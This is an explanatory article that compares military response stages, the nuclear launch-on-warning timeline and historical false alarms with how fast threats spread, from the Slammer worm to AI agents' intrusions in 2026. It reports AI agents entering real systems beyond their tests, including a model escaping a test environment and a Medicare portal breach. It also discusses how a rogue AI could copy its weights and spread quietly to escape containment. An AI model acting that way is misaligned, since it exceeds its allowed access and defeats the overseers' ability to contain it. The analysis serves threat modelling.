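# Military response times compared with the speed of automated threats

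## The stages of a military response

Military response time is the time from the first sign of a threat until armed forces have the intended effect on it. It ranges from minutes, for a decision to launch nuclear missiles, to months, for moving a large army overseas. Air forces and missile crews have worked for decades to shorten it, mostly with human enemies in mind.

Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system, called a rogue AI, operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is very costly or impossible. Software can copy itself in less time than a government needs to convene a meeting, so it matters whether any armed force could disable the computers, power or networks behind a rogue AI within hours. A single figure for total response time is a poor guide to this, because an air force might be able to reach any building in a country within an hour but still need a week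 to identify the right one.

### Where the time goes

Detection is the time someone needs to recognize the first sign as a threat. For example, a radar operator might see an airliner leave its route and find that it has stopped answering the radio. The change of course shows on the screen at once, but the operator still has to rule out a broken radio.

Attribution means establishing who or what is behind an attack. When mortar shells land on a base, radar can trace their arc back to a firing point, but officers then have to work out whose crew fired from there.

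The next stage is getting permission from the authorization chain, the sequence of people who must approve an action before it may begin. The chain can be one lieutenant or a whole alliance. In NATO's 1999 air campaign against Serbia, more than a dozen nations voted on possible targets, and approval took an average of 14 days per target, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* (2003).

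Target identification, which is easy to confuse with attribution, means establishing which physical object to act against, where it is, and that it is what people think it is. Major General Daniel Leaf, then in charge of operational requirements for the US Air Force, described two training flights. On one, a controller guided British Harrier pilots towards a target by radio, landmark by landmark, and they needed about ten minutes to find it. On the other, F-16 pilots received the target's location and description over a data link and had it in sight in under a minute.

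Movement brings people or weapons to where they can act. Leaf said that if the aircraft is 20 minutes away, no data link will produce a strike in nine minutes. Effect is the time from the action to the change the commander wanted. A bomb wrecks a radar dish on impact, but cutting off a generator's fuel deliveries doesn't stop the generator until its tank is empty.

The last stage is damage assessment, which determines whether the action worked. Analysts begin this work at impact, when the weapon's own camera stops transmitting. After the 1999 campaign, experts had to visit sites on the ground to tell destroyed Serbian vehicles from decoys, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). A hole in a roof is also weak evidence of damage to the machines underneath. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US military's targeting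 manual, therefore has analysts assess the physical damage first, then the loss of function, then the effects on the wider system. They must also estimate how long the enemy will need for repairs.

### The sum, and what can overlap

If every stage waits for the one before it, the stages simply add up:

*Response time = detection + attribution + authorization + target identification + movement + effect*

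Damage assessment follows the effect, so it adds nothing when the first attempt succeeds; it is only how the commander learns that the clock has stopped. When the first attempt fails, assessment enters the sum, together with whatever the force must do again:

*Added time per further attempt = damage assessment + any repeated authorization, identification or movement + effect*

In practice the first sum is close to a worst case, because some stages can run side by side. Fighters can take off while people on the ground are still working out who is aboard the silent airliner. With movement starting at detection, the sum becomes:

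*Response time = detection + the longer of (attribution + authorization + target identification) and movement + effect*

In a hypothetical case, the three middle stages take 40 minutes in total and the flight takes 30. Running them at the same time cuts the time between detection and action from 70 minutes to 40. Faster aircraft would not reduce it further, because they would still have to wait for approval.

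Other stages depend on earlier ones. Officials cannot authorize a response to a threat nobody has noticed, though they can approve one in advance for a kind of threat they expect. Moving forces requires at least a rough location, and a strike requires a precise one. Assessment cannot start until there is something to assess. Whether attribution has to come first depends on the response. A ship's crew will shoot down an incoming missile without knowing who fired it, but a government that wants to bomb a building in another country will usually want to identify the attacker first.

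### Find, fix, track, target, engage, assess

Air force officers call much of this sequence the kill chain. In 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, predicted that early in the 21st century it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything moving on the Earth's surface. The phrase became an unofficial slogan, and officers later added "engage" and "assess".

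Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's definitions, finding means detecting something that might be a target. Fixing means turning more sensors on it, confirming what it is, locating it precisely enough to act against it, and estimating how long it will remain vulnerable. Tracking means watching it until the desired effect occurs. If the sensors lose it, the crew will probably have to fix it again, and perhaps find it again.

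The "target" step involves most of the paperwork. Staff check the object against the law of war, the rules of engagement (the orders on when a force may fire) and the lists of things nobody may strike. They choose a weapon, estimate the harm to bystanders, clear other forces out of the way and obtain a decision on whether to engage. According to the manual, this step can be time-consuming because it has so many requirements, and staff may begin it while earlier steps are still running. The "engage" step consists of passing the order to a crew, making sure the crew has understood it, and acting on it. The "assess" step is a first look at the result.

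One aircraft carrying both sensors and weapons can sometimes do all six stages. More often the work passes between specialists. General John Jumper, who later became chief of staff, wanted to cut the time lost in what Air & Space Forces Magazine called the "seams" between them, where one group's data would not flow into another's systems. Allies also divide the sequence a little differently. An Italian reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine describes a version that adds "exploit" before "assess" (NATO, 2016).

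Unlike the stages above, the military sequence has no step for attribution. Finding covers detection, fixing covers target identification, and targeting includes authorization. The omission is reasonable in a war already under way, because the commander knows who the enemy is. With a rogue AI, attribution may be the first thing anyone asks about. Attribution emerged as a key need in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise in which participants advised a US president during a cyberattack by AI agents.

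### Preparation time and the price of readiness

Response time starts at the first sign of a threat, so it excludes preparation time, which is spent on plans, target lists, positioning and training. Short response times depend on this preparation.

Staff study a planned target, approve it and match it to a weapon before an operation begins. A time-sensitive target turns up during the operation, and the force must strike it before it moves or acts. In the 1991 Gulf War, US aircraft with precision weapons did well against fixed targets but badly against Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers, whose crews could fire and drive away before a pilot could locate them.

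The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* states that planners can include most mobile targets in a plan, as well as fixed ones such as buildings, and that targeting should begin well before hostilities. The Joint Chiefs of Staff go further and want commanders to anticipate even time-sensitive targets, completing as much of the coordination and decision-making as possible beforehand. Once it is settled what counts as such a target, who may order the strike and how much risk to civilians is acceptable, the remaining task is to find the target.

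An alert force, meaning crews and weapons kept ready to act within a fixed time of an order, also costs money every day, even when nothing happens. Switzerland did not have one in February 2014, when an Ethiopian Airlines co-pilot hijacked his own flight and landed it in Geneva just after six in the morning. The Swiss Air Force sent no escort because it did not operate before eight on weekdays, at lunchtime or at weekends (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017, *When to Invest in Security?*). It had plenty of fighters but no crews on shift. Ueli Maurer, then defence minister, blamed a lack of money, Swissinfo reported.

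Switzerland took until the end of 2020 to close the gap. Keeping two fighters on constant call required nearly 100 extra jobs and an additional 30 million francs (about $34 million) a year, according to The Jakarta Post (2020). Few of the people involved fly; the Swiss Armed Forces' *Payerne Air Base* page lists the army's logistics organization, its cyber command, the military police and two outside companies among those supporting the base. In May 2025, the air force ran a two-week trial to learn what staff and material it would need to keep four jets ready instead of two, Swissinfo reported.

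Much of the expense of keeping forces ready comes from shift work, because filling one position day and night takes several people. *Physical Protection Systems* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1992) put the cost of a single guard post staffed for three shifts at about $185,000 a year in the prices of the time. Armed and fuelled aircraft also need guarding and maintenance, and crews on standby can't be away training. Standing plans look cheaper, but they go out of date. Analysts at regional US commands have to update databases of possible targets continuously, and a list of buildings full of computers would need updating more often than a list of bridges.

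### The test: finishing while it still matters

The speed of a response matters only relative to the time the attacker needs. In its work on protecting buildings from terrorists, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, wrote that detection, delay and response must all be complete in less time than the intruder needs to get through the defences and do the damage. Farhang and Grossklags apply the same idea to computer security, crediting a 1999 formulation by Schwartau. They compare "protection time", the time an attacker needs to succeed, with the time the defender needs to detect the attack and react.

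Applied to every case that follows, the test is that a response helps only if it finishes while the threat can still be contained:

*Response time < time from the first sign until containment is no longer possible*

For a rogue AI, the right-hand side might end when the system has copied its model weights to computers that nobody is watching. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model. A flawless strike on the original building would then destroy only one copy, which might still limit the harm but would not contain the threat.

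The first sign may also come late. Farhang and Grossklags looked at publicly disclosed hacking and malware incidents up to 2016. In the 150 with an exact discovery time, victims took an average of 198 days to notice. Only four incidents had exact figures for both discovery and theft, and in all four the data had left before the victim discovered the breach. This evidence is thin and fairly old, and disclosed breaches are not a fair sample of all breaches. Still, these cases suggest that a response can start well after the threat does.

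Defenders can also increase the time an attacker needs. A fence delays an intruder, which gives guards more time to respond. Restrictions on what a data centre's computers can send out would similarly delay an AI copying itself, provided they hold. But the Office of Technology Assessment noted that trained and well-equipped attackers had got through some seemingly impenetrable barriers quite rapidly.

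### What "AI-controlled infrastructure" could be

The phrase covers both the things an AI needs in order to run and the things it operates. Data centres, power supplies and networks belong mainly to the first group, and robots and industrial control systems to the second. The traits that the Joint Chiefs of Staff tell planners to record for any target help to distinguish the two groups. They include whether the target can move, what it depends on, and whether something else can take over its function.

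A data centre is a familiar kind of target for an air force that knows its location. It cannot move, and it depends on electricity and cooling, which often means exposed power lines, generators and ventilation equipment. The difficulty is finding where an AI is running and confirming that it isn't running anywhere else. Current models already run across multiple data centres, as Vox pointed out, and a rogue AI could copy itself across the servers it had access to in order to survive.

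Power supply is even more exposed, because substations and transmission lines stand in the open, but attacking it affects a data centre only indirectly. Batteries and on-site generators can keep the data centre running for some time after the grid fails, while homes and hospitals on the same lines may lose power immediately. An attacker would therefore face the political consequences before the data centre shut down.

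Networks have no single location. They consist of cables, exchange buildings, routers and the software that directs traffic among them. Military planners treat the physical and logical layers separately. Routers can often send traffic around a cut cable. Even cutting every connection only isolates the computers on either side, and a model on those computers keeps running.

Because a robot may move, it is a time-sensitive target, as hard to find and track as the Scuds were. There may also be thousands of robots. Jamming the radio link could stop many at once if their controlling software runs in a distant data centre, but robots that run the software on board would have to be stopped one by one.

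Industrial control systems are the computers that open valves, start pumps and regulate turbines in waterworks, factories and power stations. The defender usually wants to keep the plant and remove only whatever has taken control of it, and blowing up the controller may cause the accident the response was meant to prevent. In the US system, a risk of water contamination or a chemical release can also make a target "sensitive", and planned action against a sensitive target goes to the president or the defence secretary for approval. A plant engineer who can switch the pumps to manual control may well act faster than either official.

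## How fast automated threats spread: the Slammer worm and AI agents in 2026

Some of the best measurements of how quickly a threat can spread come from the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself between computers without human help. In January 2003, it reached most of the computers it could infect within ten minutes. In 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, broke into real networks. They worked more slowly than the worm, but their break-ins sometimes went unnoticed for months.

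### Slammer in January 2003

The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software that the company had already released a fix for. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, give or take a second. Within ten minutes the worm had infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines. The researchers counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour, but the true total was higher because their monitors did not detect every infected machine.

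At Slammer's doubling time of 8.5 seconds, one infected machine would become about 65,000 after sixteen doublings, in 2 minutes 16 seconds. The Code Red worm of 2001 infected more machines than Slammer, over 359,000, but its numbers doubled only every 37 minutes, so sixteen doublings would take almost ten hours.

Slammer spread quickly because the whole program was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet of data. An infected machine could therefore send copies to random internet addresses without waiting for replies. The earlier worm Code Red had to open a connection to each address first, and spent most of its time waiting. Early in the outbreak, the average machine infected with Slammer tried about 4,000 addresses a second.

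Nobody stopped Slammer. It ran short of new victims and of bandwidth. The shortage of victims affects any worm that picks addresses at random, and it follows the formula for logistic growth:

*Growth rate = K × a × (1 − a)*

Here *a* is the share of vulnerable machines that already have the worm, and *K* is the rate at which each infected machine initially finds new victims. While *a* is tiny, growth is exponential. Once half the vulnerable machines are infected, half of the attempts that reach a vulnerable machine hit one that already has the worm, so each copy gains new victims at half its original rate. Slammer followed this curve closely until its attempts to spread abruptly stopped increasing. By then its copies were competing for the same crowded links, and some networks had shut down under the load.

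*Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that many sites were blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, which was quick by human standards. Conditions for blocking were nearly ideal, because Slammer's packets were easy to recognize and little important traffic resembled them. The blocks eased congestion but did not limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. During Code Red's early growth, an hour's delay would have let the number of infected machines roughly triple, but most of the internet could still have been protected. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against worms as fast as Slammer have to be automatic.

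### How quickly intruders move now

Most break-ins look nothing like a worm. An intruder gets into one machine, looks around, and then moves to another. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells security software, calls the interval between the first machine and the next "breakout time". For criminal intrusions in 2025 it averaged 29 minutes. The average in the company's 2018 report was 1 hour 58 minutes, according to Columbus (2026), in *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete*. Columbus also gathered figures from Mandiant (part of Google), Unit 42 (part of Palo Alto Networks) and Amazon, each of which timed something different:

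| Measured by | Interval | Time |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | First machine to second machine | 29 minutes on average, 27 seconds at the fastest (2025) |
| Mandiant | First intruder's entry to handover to a second group | 22 seconds, median (2025) |
| Unit 42 | First entry to theft of data | 72 minutes in the fastest cases |
| Amazon | A complete attack by one AI agent on a decoy machine | 12 minutes 42 seconds (July 2026) |

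All four companies sell security products or services, and alarming numbers help sell them. They also see only some of the world's intrusions, mostly those against their own customers. The shortest times are extremes, and Amazon's comes from a single case involving a machine set up to be attacked. Mandiant's 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022, needs particular care because the first group often breaks in on behalf of a second, and increasingly installs the second group's tools before handing over. The criminals look fast partly because they prepared beforehand, as a fighter crew on alert does.

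Still, the figures all show times falling, and AI agents are a plausible reason for them to fall further. Adam Meyers, who runs CrowdStrike's intelligence work, told Columbus that a human attacker types dozens of commands an hour while an agent issues about 1,500. *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026), event coverage that CrowdStrike sponsored, reports that Meyers also described an agent that ran 1,100 commands in 58 minutes. In an Argentine healthcare organization's network, an agent changed its approach 29 seconds after the defences blocked it, and 17 minutes later it had taken password data.

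Defenders also have less time to prepare. Slammer appeared about six months after a researcher found the flaw it used. CrowdStrike has since examined exploited flaws that had public demonstration code, and found that attackers struck 91% of them within 48 hours and the fastest in 35 minutes, according to Cerrudo (2026), in *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds*.

CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, says there is "no gap left to measure" between an intruder breaking into the first machine and reaching the second. That is hard to reconcile with the 2025 average of 29 minutes, though the company has recorded far more intrusions by agents since then. The gap was already too short for most defenders. CrowdStrike used to advise detecting an intrusion in one minute, investigating it in ten and fixing it in 60, but Meyers now calls that rule "kind of dead".

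On 21 September 2026 attackers got into a system at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a nonprofit run by volunteers, and AI agents carried out the rest of the attack. The institute published its response times. Columbus reports that it took 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to mount a first response and another nine hours to contain it. Instant detection would therefore have shortened the total of about 28 hours by only 1%. The volunteers had to gather in person, and a company with security staff on shift would presumably have responded faster.

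### AI agents in real systems

In Australia, detection and notification took up nearly all the time. Between about four and five in the morning on 19 June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent had been researching medical spending. (The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave the date as 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026); it was still the 18th in UTC.)

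Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the rest of the timeline, based on emails and messages that the government later released to parliament. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of past agent runs. The company waited another 29 days before emailing Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The email arrived at 2:42 am on Thursday 10 September in an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it on Friday afternoon during a daily check. They began testing for the flaw after the weekend and confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email.

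The agency's confirmation came 88 days after the breach, and only the last five of those days were due to the email. OpenAI found no sign that its agent had kept any access, so the delay probably did little damage in this case. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized and admitted that it should have responded better.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also found its cases by searching past records. It began the search on 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier that some OpenAI models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face. By 24 July, Anthropic had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had entered real organizations' systems during security tests that were supposed to be offline. It contacted the organizations on 27 July, and the two it reached had not noticed the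 intrusions, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

The first search missed a fourth incident, which occurred in January but was not discovered until August, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). A much wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

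The test runs in the four incidents each lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours. That is slow compared with Slammer, and an engineer watching a run would have had time to end it. Automatic defences stepped in once, when a hosting site's security system removed software that Claude Mythos 5 had put online. The software had been available for about an hour, and 15 real systems had already run it.

In the autumn, agents run by a startup called Cathedral entered some of Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours, according to Abdullahi's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (2026). Cathedral sells AI security tools, so it benefits from publicity about a fast break-in. The figure also depends on when the count begins, because Anthropic said Cathedral had first spent several days failing to get into Anthropic's own software, then switched to products from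 outside suppliers, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Washington Post's reporting. Detection worked better in this case. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. The agents did not reach any model weights.

### Copying a large model

An AI that could get hold of its own weights would still have to move them, and the time this takes is simple to calculate:

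*Copying time = file size in bits ÷ link speed in bits per second*

A one-terabyte model file is 8 trillion bits, so copying it over a link that carries 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) per second takes 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. This assumes that nothing else is using the link and that the disks at both ends keep up. At one gigabit per second, the copy takes 2 hours 13 minutes. If the data centre caps outgoing traffic at 10 megabits per second, it takes more than nine days.

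On fast links, copying is not a major obstacle. Suppose every new copy of a one-terabyte model could immediately start sending out another at 10 gigabits per second. Sixteen doublings would take about three and a half hours and leave some 65,000 copies, but most would have nothing to run on. Slammer ran on any machine it could infect, but a large model needs its weights in the fast memory of specialized chips to run at a useful speed. If each chip holds 100 gigabytes, each copy would need ten chips, and running all 65,000 would take about 650,000. An office computer with 16 gigabytes of memory could hold less than 2% of the model.

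Suitable hardware may therefore limit the spread more than copying time does, but this limit is weaker than it looks. Engineers can compress a model so that it needs fewer chips, and a smaller model might be capable enough. A copy on an ordinary disk also matters for containment, because a person or another program could later load it onto better machines. An AI can also control other computers without copying itself to them. In the incidents that Anthropic investigated, the models stayed where they were and reached outside systems over the internet.

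### What is measured and what is guessed

Slammer's doubling time describes the spread of a program that could attack only one kind of software, in only one way. The agents in the 2026 cases could change their approach when something failed, but the cases don't show agents multiplying. Anthropic found that each run involved a single copy of Claude working alone, and that no model had copied itself elsewhere in the first three incidents it examined. Humans ran both the criminal campaigns and Cathedral's agents.

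A rogue AI that spreads like Slammer and adapts like an agent is an extrapolation from these two kinds of evidence. It may be reasonable to plan for, but its speed is unknown. Ordinary criminals move through a network to find something worth stealing and have no reason to keep doubling the number of machines they hold. It would therefore be wrong to treat CrowdStrike's 29 minutes as their doubling time, which would give an intruder 65,000 machines in under eight hours. For an AI trying to survive, that rate might be too slow or too fast. Slammer depended on one flaw shared by tens of thousands of machines, whereas an agent might have to find a different way into each network.

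An AI might also have good reasons to spread slowly. People noticed Slammer because it clogged the networks it used. Moore and colleagues thought that if it had stopped after ten minutes, identifying the attack would probably have taken hours or days, and many infected machines might never have been found. Even though it did not stop, researchers struggled to list the infected machines. With earlier worms, they could watch one large block of addresses and record every machine that tried to connect. But a programming error made each copy of Slammer try only part of the internet, so many copies never contacted the addresses being watched. An AI that did not clog networks would be harder to trace, so researchers would be less likely to find every copy.

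The difficulty with a threat like that is detecting it, and faster forces do not help with detection. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice what its agent had done in Australia. A military unit that could act within an hour of being told would have been almost as late as one that needed a day.

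## Nuclear launch on warning: a decision in minutes

Satellites watch constantly for the heat of rocket engines, so they can detect a nuclear missile launch in about a minute. The fastest US military response relies on this early signal. It is called launch on warning, or launch under attack, and means firing nuclear missiles after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. The first US missiles could launch about 22 minutes after the enemy's, including the time for a briefing and a decision by the president.

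### Minute by minute

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) describes how the US launch decision would unfold if Russia attacked. Bruce Blair had been a launch officer for Minuteman missiles, the intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) that the US keeps in underground silos, and later became a persistent critic of launching them on warning.

| Time after Russian launch | What happens |
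|---|---|
| 1 minute | Satellites detect the hot exhaust and send the data to several command centres at once |
| 4 minutes | Warning crews report no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America |
| 4 to 9 minutes | If confidence is medium or high, staff alert the president and connect the advisers they can reach |
| 9 to 10 minutes | The head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, briefs the president and recommends an option |
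| 10 to 17 minutes | Ground radars pick up the missiles, crews confirm the attack, and the president deliberates |
| 17 to 17.5 minutes | The president chooses an option and proves his or her identity with a code |
| 18 to 20 minutes | The Pentagon sends the launch order |
| 20 to 22 minutes | Crews check the order, set the targets and unlock the missiles |
| 22 to 27 minutes | ICBMs leave their silos |
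| 27 to 30 minutes | Russian warheads begin to explode in the United States |
| 35 to 40 minutes | Submarines begin firing, one missile every 15 seconds from each |
| 50 to 60 minutes | US missiles reach Russia |
| 8 to 12 hours | Bombers begin to fire cruise missiles or drop bombs |

These times are one expert's estimates, and many of the official details are secret. The order is about half the length of a tweet. It goes from the Pentagon straight to the crews, with the codes they need to verify it and unlock the weapons. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and ten other senior people are supposed to join the president's call, but some have failed to join in time, both in exercises and in real situations. Those who join only listen unless the president asks for their views.

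US missiles don't reach Russia until minute 50 or 60, but crews have to finish launching them by about minute 27, because ICBMs still in their silos when the Russian warheads arrive may never fire. Launching in time saves the American missiles but doesn't stop any of the Russian ones. In 1979 William Odom, then on the White House national security staff, objected that a launch under attack would hit "empty Soviet silos", according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2019), a private research group.

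Bombers are far slower, taking eight to twelve hours because of both distance and readiness. US bombers are not on alert and need time to get ready, according to *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress ordered and the Institute for Defense Analyses carried out. In 1980 they were on alert, and within two minutes of a warning a duty officer could have their crews on the way to start the engines.

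### How long the president has

Estimates of the president's own share of the time vary widely. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, gives two to three minutes at best. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) gives less than ten, and Blair's timeline gives about seven. Each figure is a remainder, the part of the missile's flight that is left once everyone else has done their work:

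*President's time = flight time − (warning + briefing) − (sending the order + launching)*

In Blair's timeline, warning and briefing take ten minutes. Launching takes another ten, from the president's choice at minute 17 to the departure of the last ICBM at minute 27. The president therefore has seven minutes to decide if the first Russian warhead lands at minute 27, or ten if it lands at minute 30. If staff needed just two more minutes to reach the president and crews needed two more to launch, the seven minutes would shrink to three, which is Lewis's figure.

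The estimates also cover different activities. The Congressional Research Service includes the time the president needs to absorb the information, while Lewis counts only the time spent weighing options. Blair's seven minutes include further updates from the briefers, so the president would have less than seven minutes of undisturbed thought.

Missiles fired from submarines near the US coast might arrive in about 15 minutes, half the time an ICBM needs, according to the Congressional Research Service. The procedure takes 20 minutes, five minutes longer than the flight, which would leave the president no time to decide. People would presumably rush some of the steps, but the first warheads might be aimed at targets other than the silos. Hart and Goldwater (1980) warned their Senate committee in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that submarine missiles could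 destroy a large part of the ground-based sensors and command posts. Chambers and colleagues consider an attack on the national leadership the most worrying case for decision time, since a president who expects to die may feel pressure to give the order at once. Blair thinks stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines would probably escape detection all the way to their targets, leaving no time at all.

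Better sensors can no longer add much warning time. The radars of the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes of warning, and satellites later raised this to 25 to 30 minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Chambers and colleagues estimate that even perfect detection would add no more than seconds or minutes, since the missile's flight takes only about half an hour.

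### What the speed depends on

The United States uses satellites and radars to look for missiles, and crews watch the data around the clock. Satellites detect the heat of the engine and radars detect the missile itself. Warning staff accept an attack as real only if two sources that rely on different physics agree. Hart and Goldwater found that in 1979 warning staff held 1,544 routine conferences about harmless signals or changes to the sensors, and another 78 about possible threats to North America. Attribution takes almost no time, at least for missiles fired from land, because their tracks point back to the launch site.

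The president's options are also prepared in advance. A military aide carries a book of war plans and communications equipment in a case known as the "football". The president picks a plan, or can ask Strategic Command for a different one if there is time. The authorization chain is very short, and far faster than NATO's votes on targets in 1999. By law, neither Congress nor any officer has to agree to the order, and neither can overrule it. According to the Congressional Research Service, an officer who doubted that an order was legal would be more likely to start a discussion than to refuse.

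Rehearsal keeps the last steps short. Blair practised launch on warning a hundred times as a Minuteman officer between 1972 and 1974, the National Security Archive reports. But most of the people likely to advise a president have had minimal exposure to the process, according to Chambers and colleagues, and it is hard to get them to attend exercises. Exercises also carry a risk. Blair knew of one in which Strategic Command passed on a practice launch order as a real one.

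Finally, the crews don't have to search for targets. War planners have listed the most urgent ones since the early Cold War, including missile bases, air bases and command centres, and most of these don't move. US missiles are normally aimed at the open ocean in case of an accidental launch, but crews can retarget them quickly. Crews lose this advantage when targets move. Chambers and colleagues give the example of North Korean launch vehicles leaving their base for scattered hiding places, where US forces would have much more trouble finding them.

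### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Early on 9 November 1979, screens showed a massive Soviet attack at several US command posts, including NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command responsible for missile warning. Test data simulating an attack had entered the live warning computers by mistake, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. The National Security Archive says the simulation was part of a software test and moved to the live display "inexplicably". It calls the popular story that a technician loaded a training tape a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

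Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board. According to a memoir by Robert Gates, later head of the CIA, an aide woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report 250 missiles, and then reported 2,200. Brzezinski estimated that the president would have three to seven minutes to decide. He was about to call the president when the aide rang again to say it was a false alarm. Notes released in 2020 reportedly cast doubt on this story.

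PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts that the alert ended because neither the radars nor the satellites showed an attack. Fairly calm relations with Moscow also helped, because they made some people sceptical from the beginning, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. NORAD afterwards moved its software testing to a separate site, which cost $16 million.

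A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarms of June 1980. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began replacing zeros with twos at random.

At about 2:26 am on 3 June, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and ICBMs, showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within two minutes, bomber crews had orders to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The screen cleared, but six minutes after the first false reading it showed 2,020 missiles. Six minutes after that, a Pentagon screen showed 200. Shortly afterwards, a display listed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed.

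Duty officers suspected an error from the start because the sensor readings on the same boards were blank, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from the defence secretary, Harold Brown, to President Carter. Hart and Goldwater add that the numbers followed no logical pattern and differed between command posts. Even so, the formal conference did not end until 32 minutes after the first false reading, and the bomber alert ended a minute later. Real ICBMs from Russia would have landed by then. The officers recognized the error quickly, but getting every command post to stand down took longer, and in the meantime an airborne command post in the Pacific had taken off.

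Three days later NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault, and the error came back. Engineers had installed software to catch a repeat, but it failed, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time. NORAD then changed the format of the line checks and added a screen that let its staff see for the first time what it was sending to the other command posts. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's figures with direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews.

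Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had been nowhere near nuclear war, since people had corrected the machines' mistake. That is fair, but the circumstances were favorable. The chip sat between the sensors and the screens, so anyone who looked at the sensor data could see that something was wrong. A fault or deception affecting both kinds of sensor would have been much harder to catch. The political scientist Scott Sagan, cited by the National Security Archive, argues that officers might have been jumpier if tension had been high or if the Soviet Union had happened to be testing missiles that night. Hart and Goldwater themselves questioned whether the staff could have handled a real attack if stray data had come first and confused them.

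### Keeping prompt launch or ending it

Critics want the United States to give up the option of launching within minutes, mainly because they fear a false alarm during a crisis. Paul Nitze, a veteran official, called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis, the National Security Archive reports. Odom thought the warning systems were not good enough to establish that the ICBMs were under attack. George W. Bush as a candidate and Barack Obama as president both questioned the practice, but neither ended it. Some critics would physically alter the missiles so that crews needed hours or days to ready them, a step known as de-alerting. The delay would give a president time to wait for better information.

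Chambers and colleagues considered de-alerting ICBMs and rejected it. They interviewed 33 experts, held a workshop and ran two tabletop exercises, though they admit that many of their conclusions are subjective. They think an enemy is less likely to attack if it knows that the ICBMs could be launched before its attack lands. They also expect de-alerting to make a crisis more dangerous, because both countries would race to make their missiles ready again and each would be tempted to strike before the other had finished. Crews who no longer trained for a daily mission would lose their skills.

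They consider a massive launch in response to a non-existent attack extremely unlikely, though they do not dismiss the danger of mistakes. No false warning has yet reached the point of a presidential decision on launching. They worry more about a misjudgement during a real war, when leaders have little time to work out what an enemy's strike has done and what it was meant to achieve. Their cheapest remedy is to train the advisers and write a handbook for nuclear crises. They also propose watching for an enemy's launch preparations, which could gain far more time than faster sensors, and making US forces and communications better able to survive an attack.

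A president may also wait out the attack and retaliate afterwards. Ronald Reagan's policy was not to rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", while leaving Soviet planners uncertain about what the US would do. The Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launch on warning, according to Dumbacher in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*. Neither waiting nor launching the ICBMs would prevent nuclear explosions on American soil. Dumbacher also describes a compromise called "decide under attack", in which the president orders retaliation at once but sets a later hour for it. She thinks the military is unlikely to adopt it.

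The possibility of waiting considerably weakens the case for speed. Chambers and colleagues themselves describe submarines on patrol as highly survivable, so a president who lost every silo could still retaliate. The deadline at minute 27 applies to only one part of the arsenal. Their remaining argument, about deterrence, may well be right, but the benefit is hard to weigh against the risk of an accident because there have been no real attacks and only a few serious false alarms from which to estimate either.

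### Leaving the decision to machines

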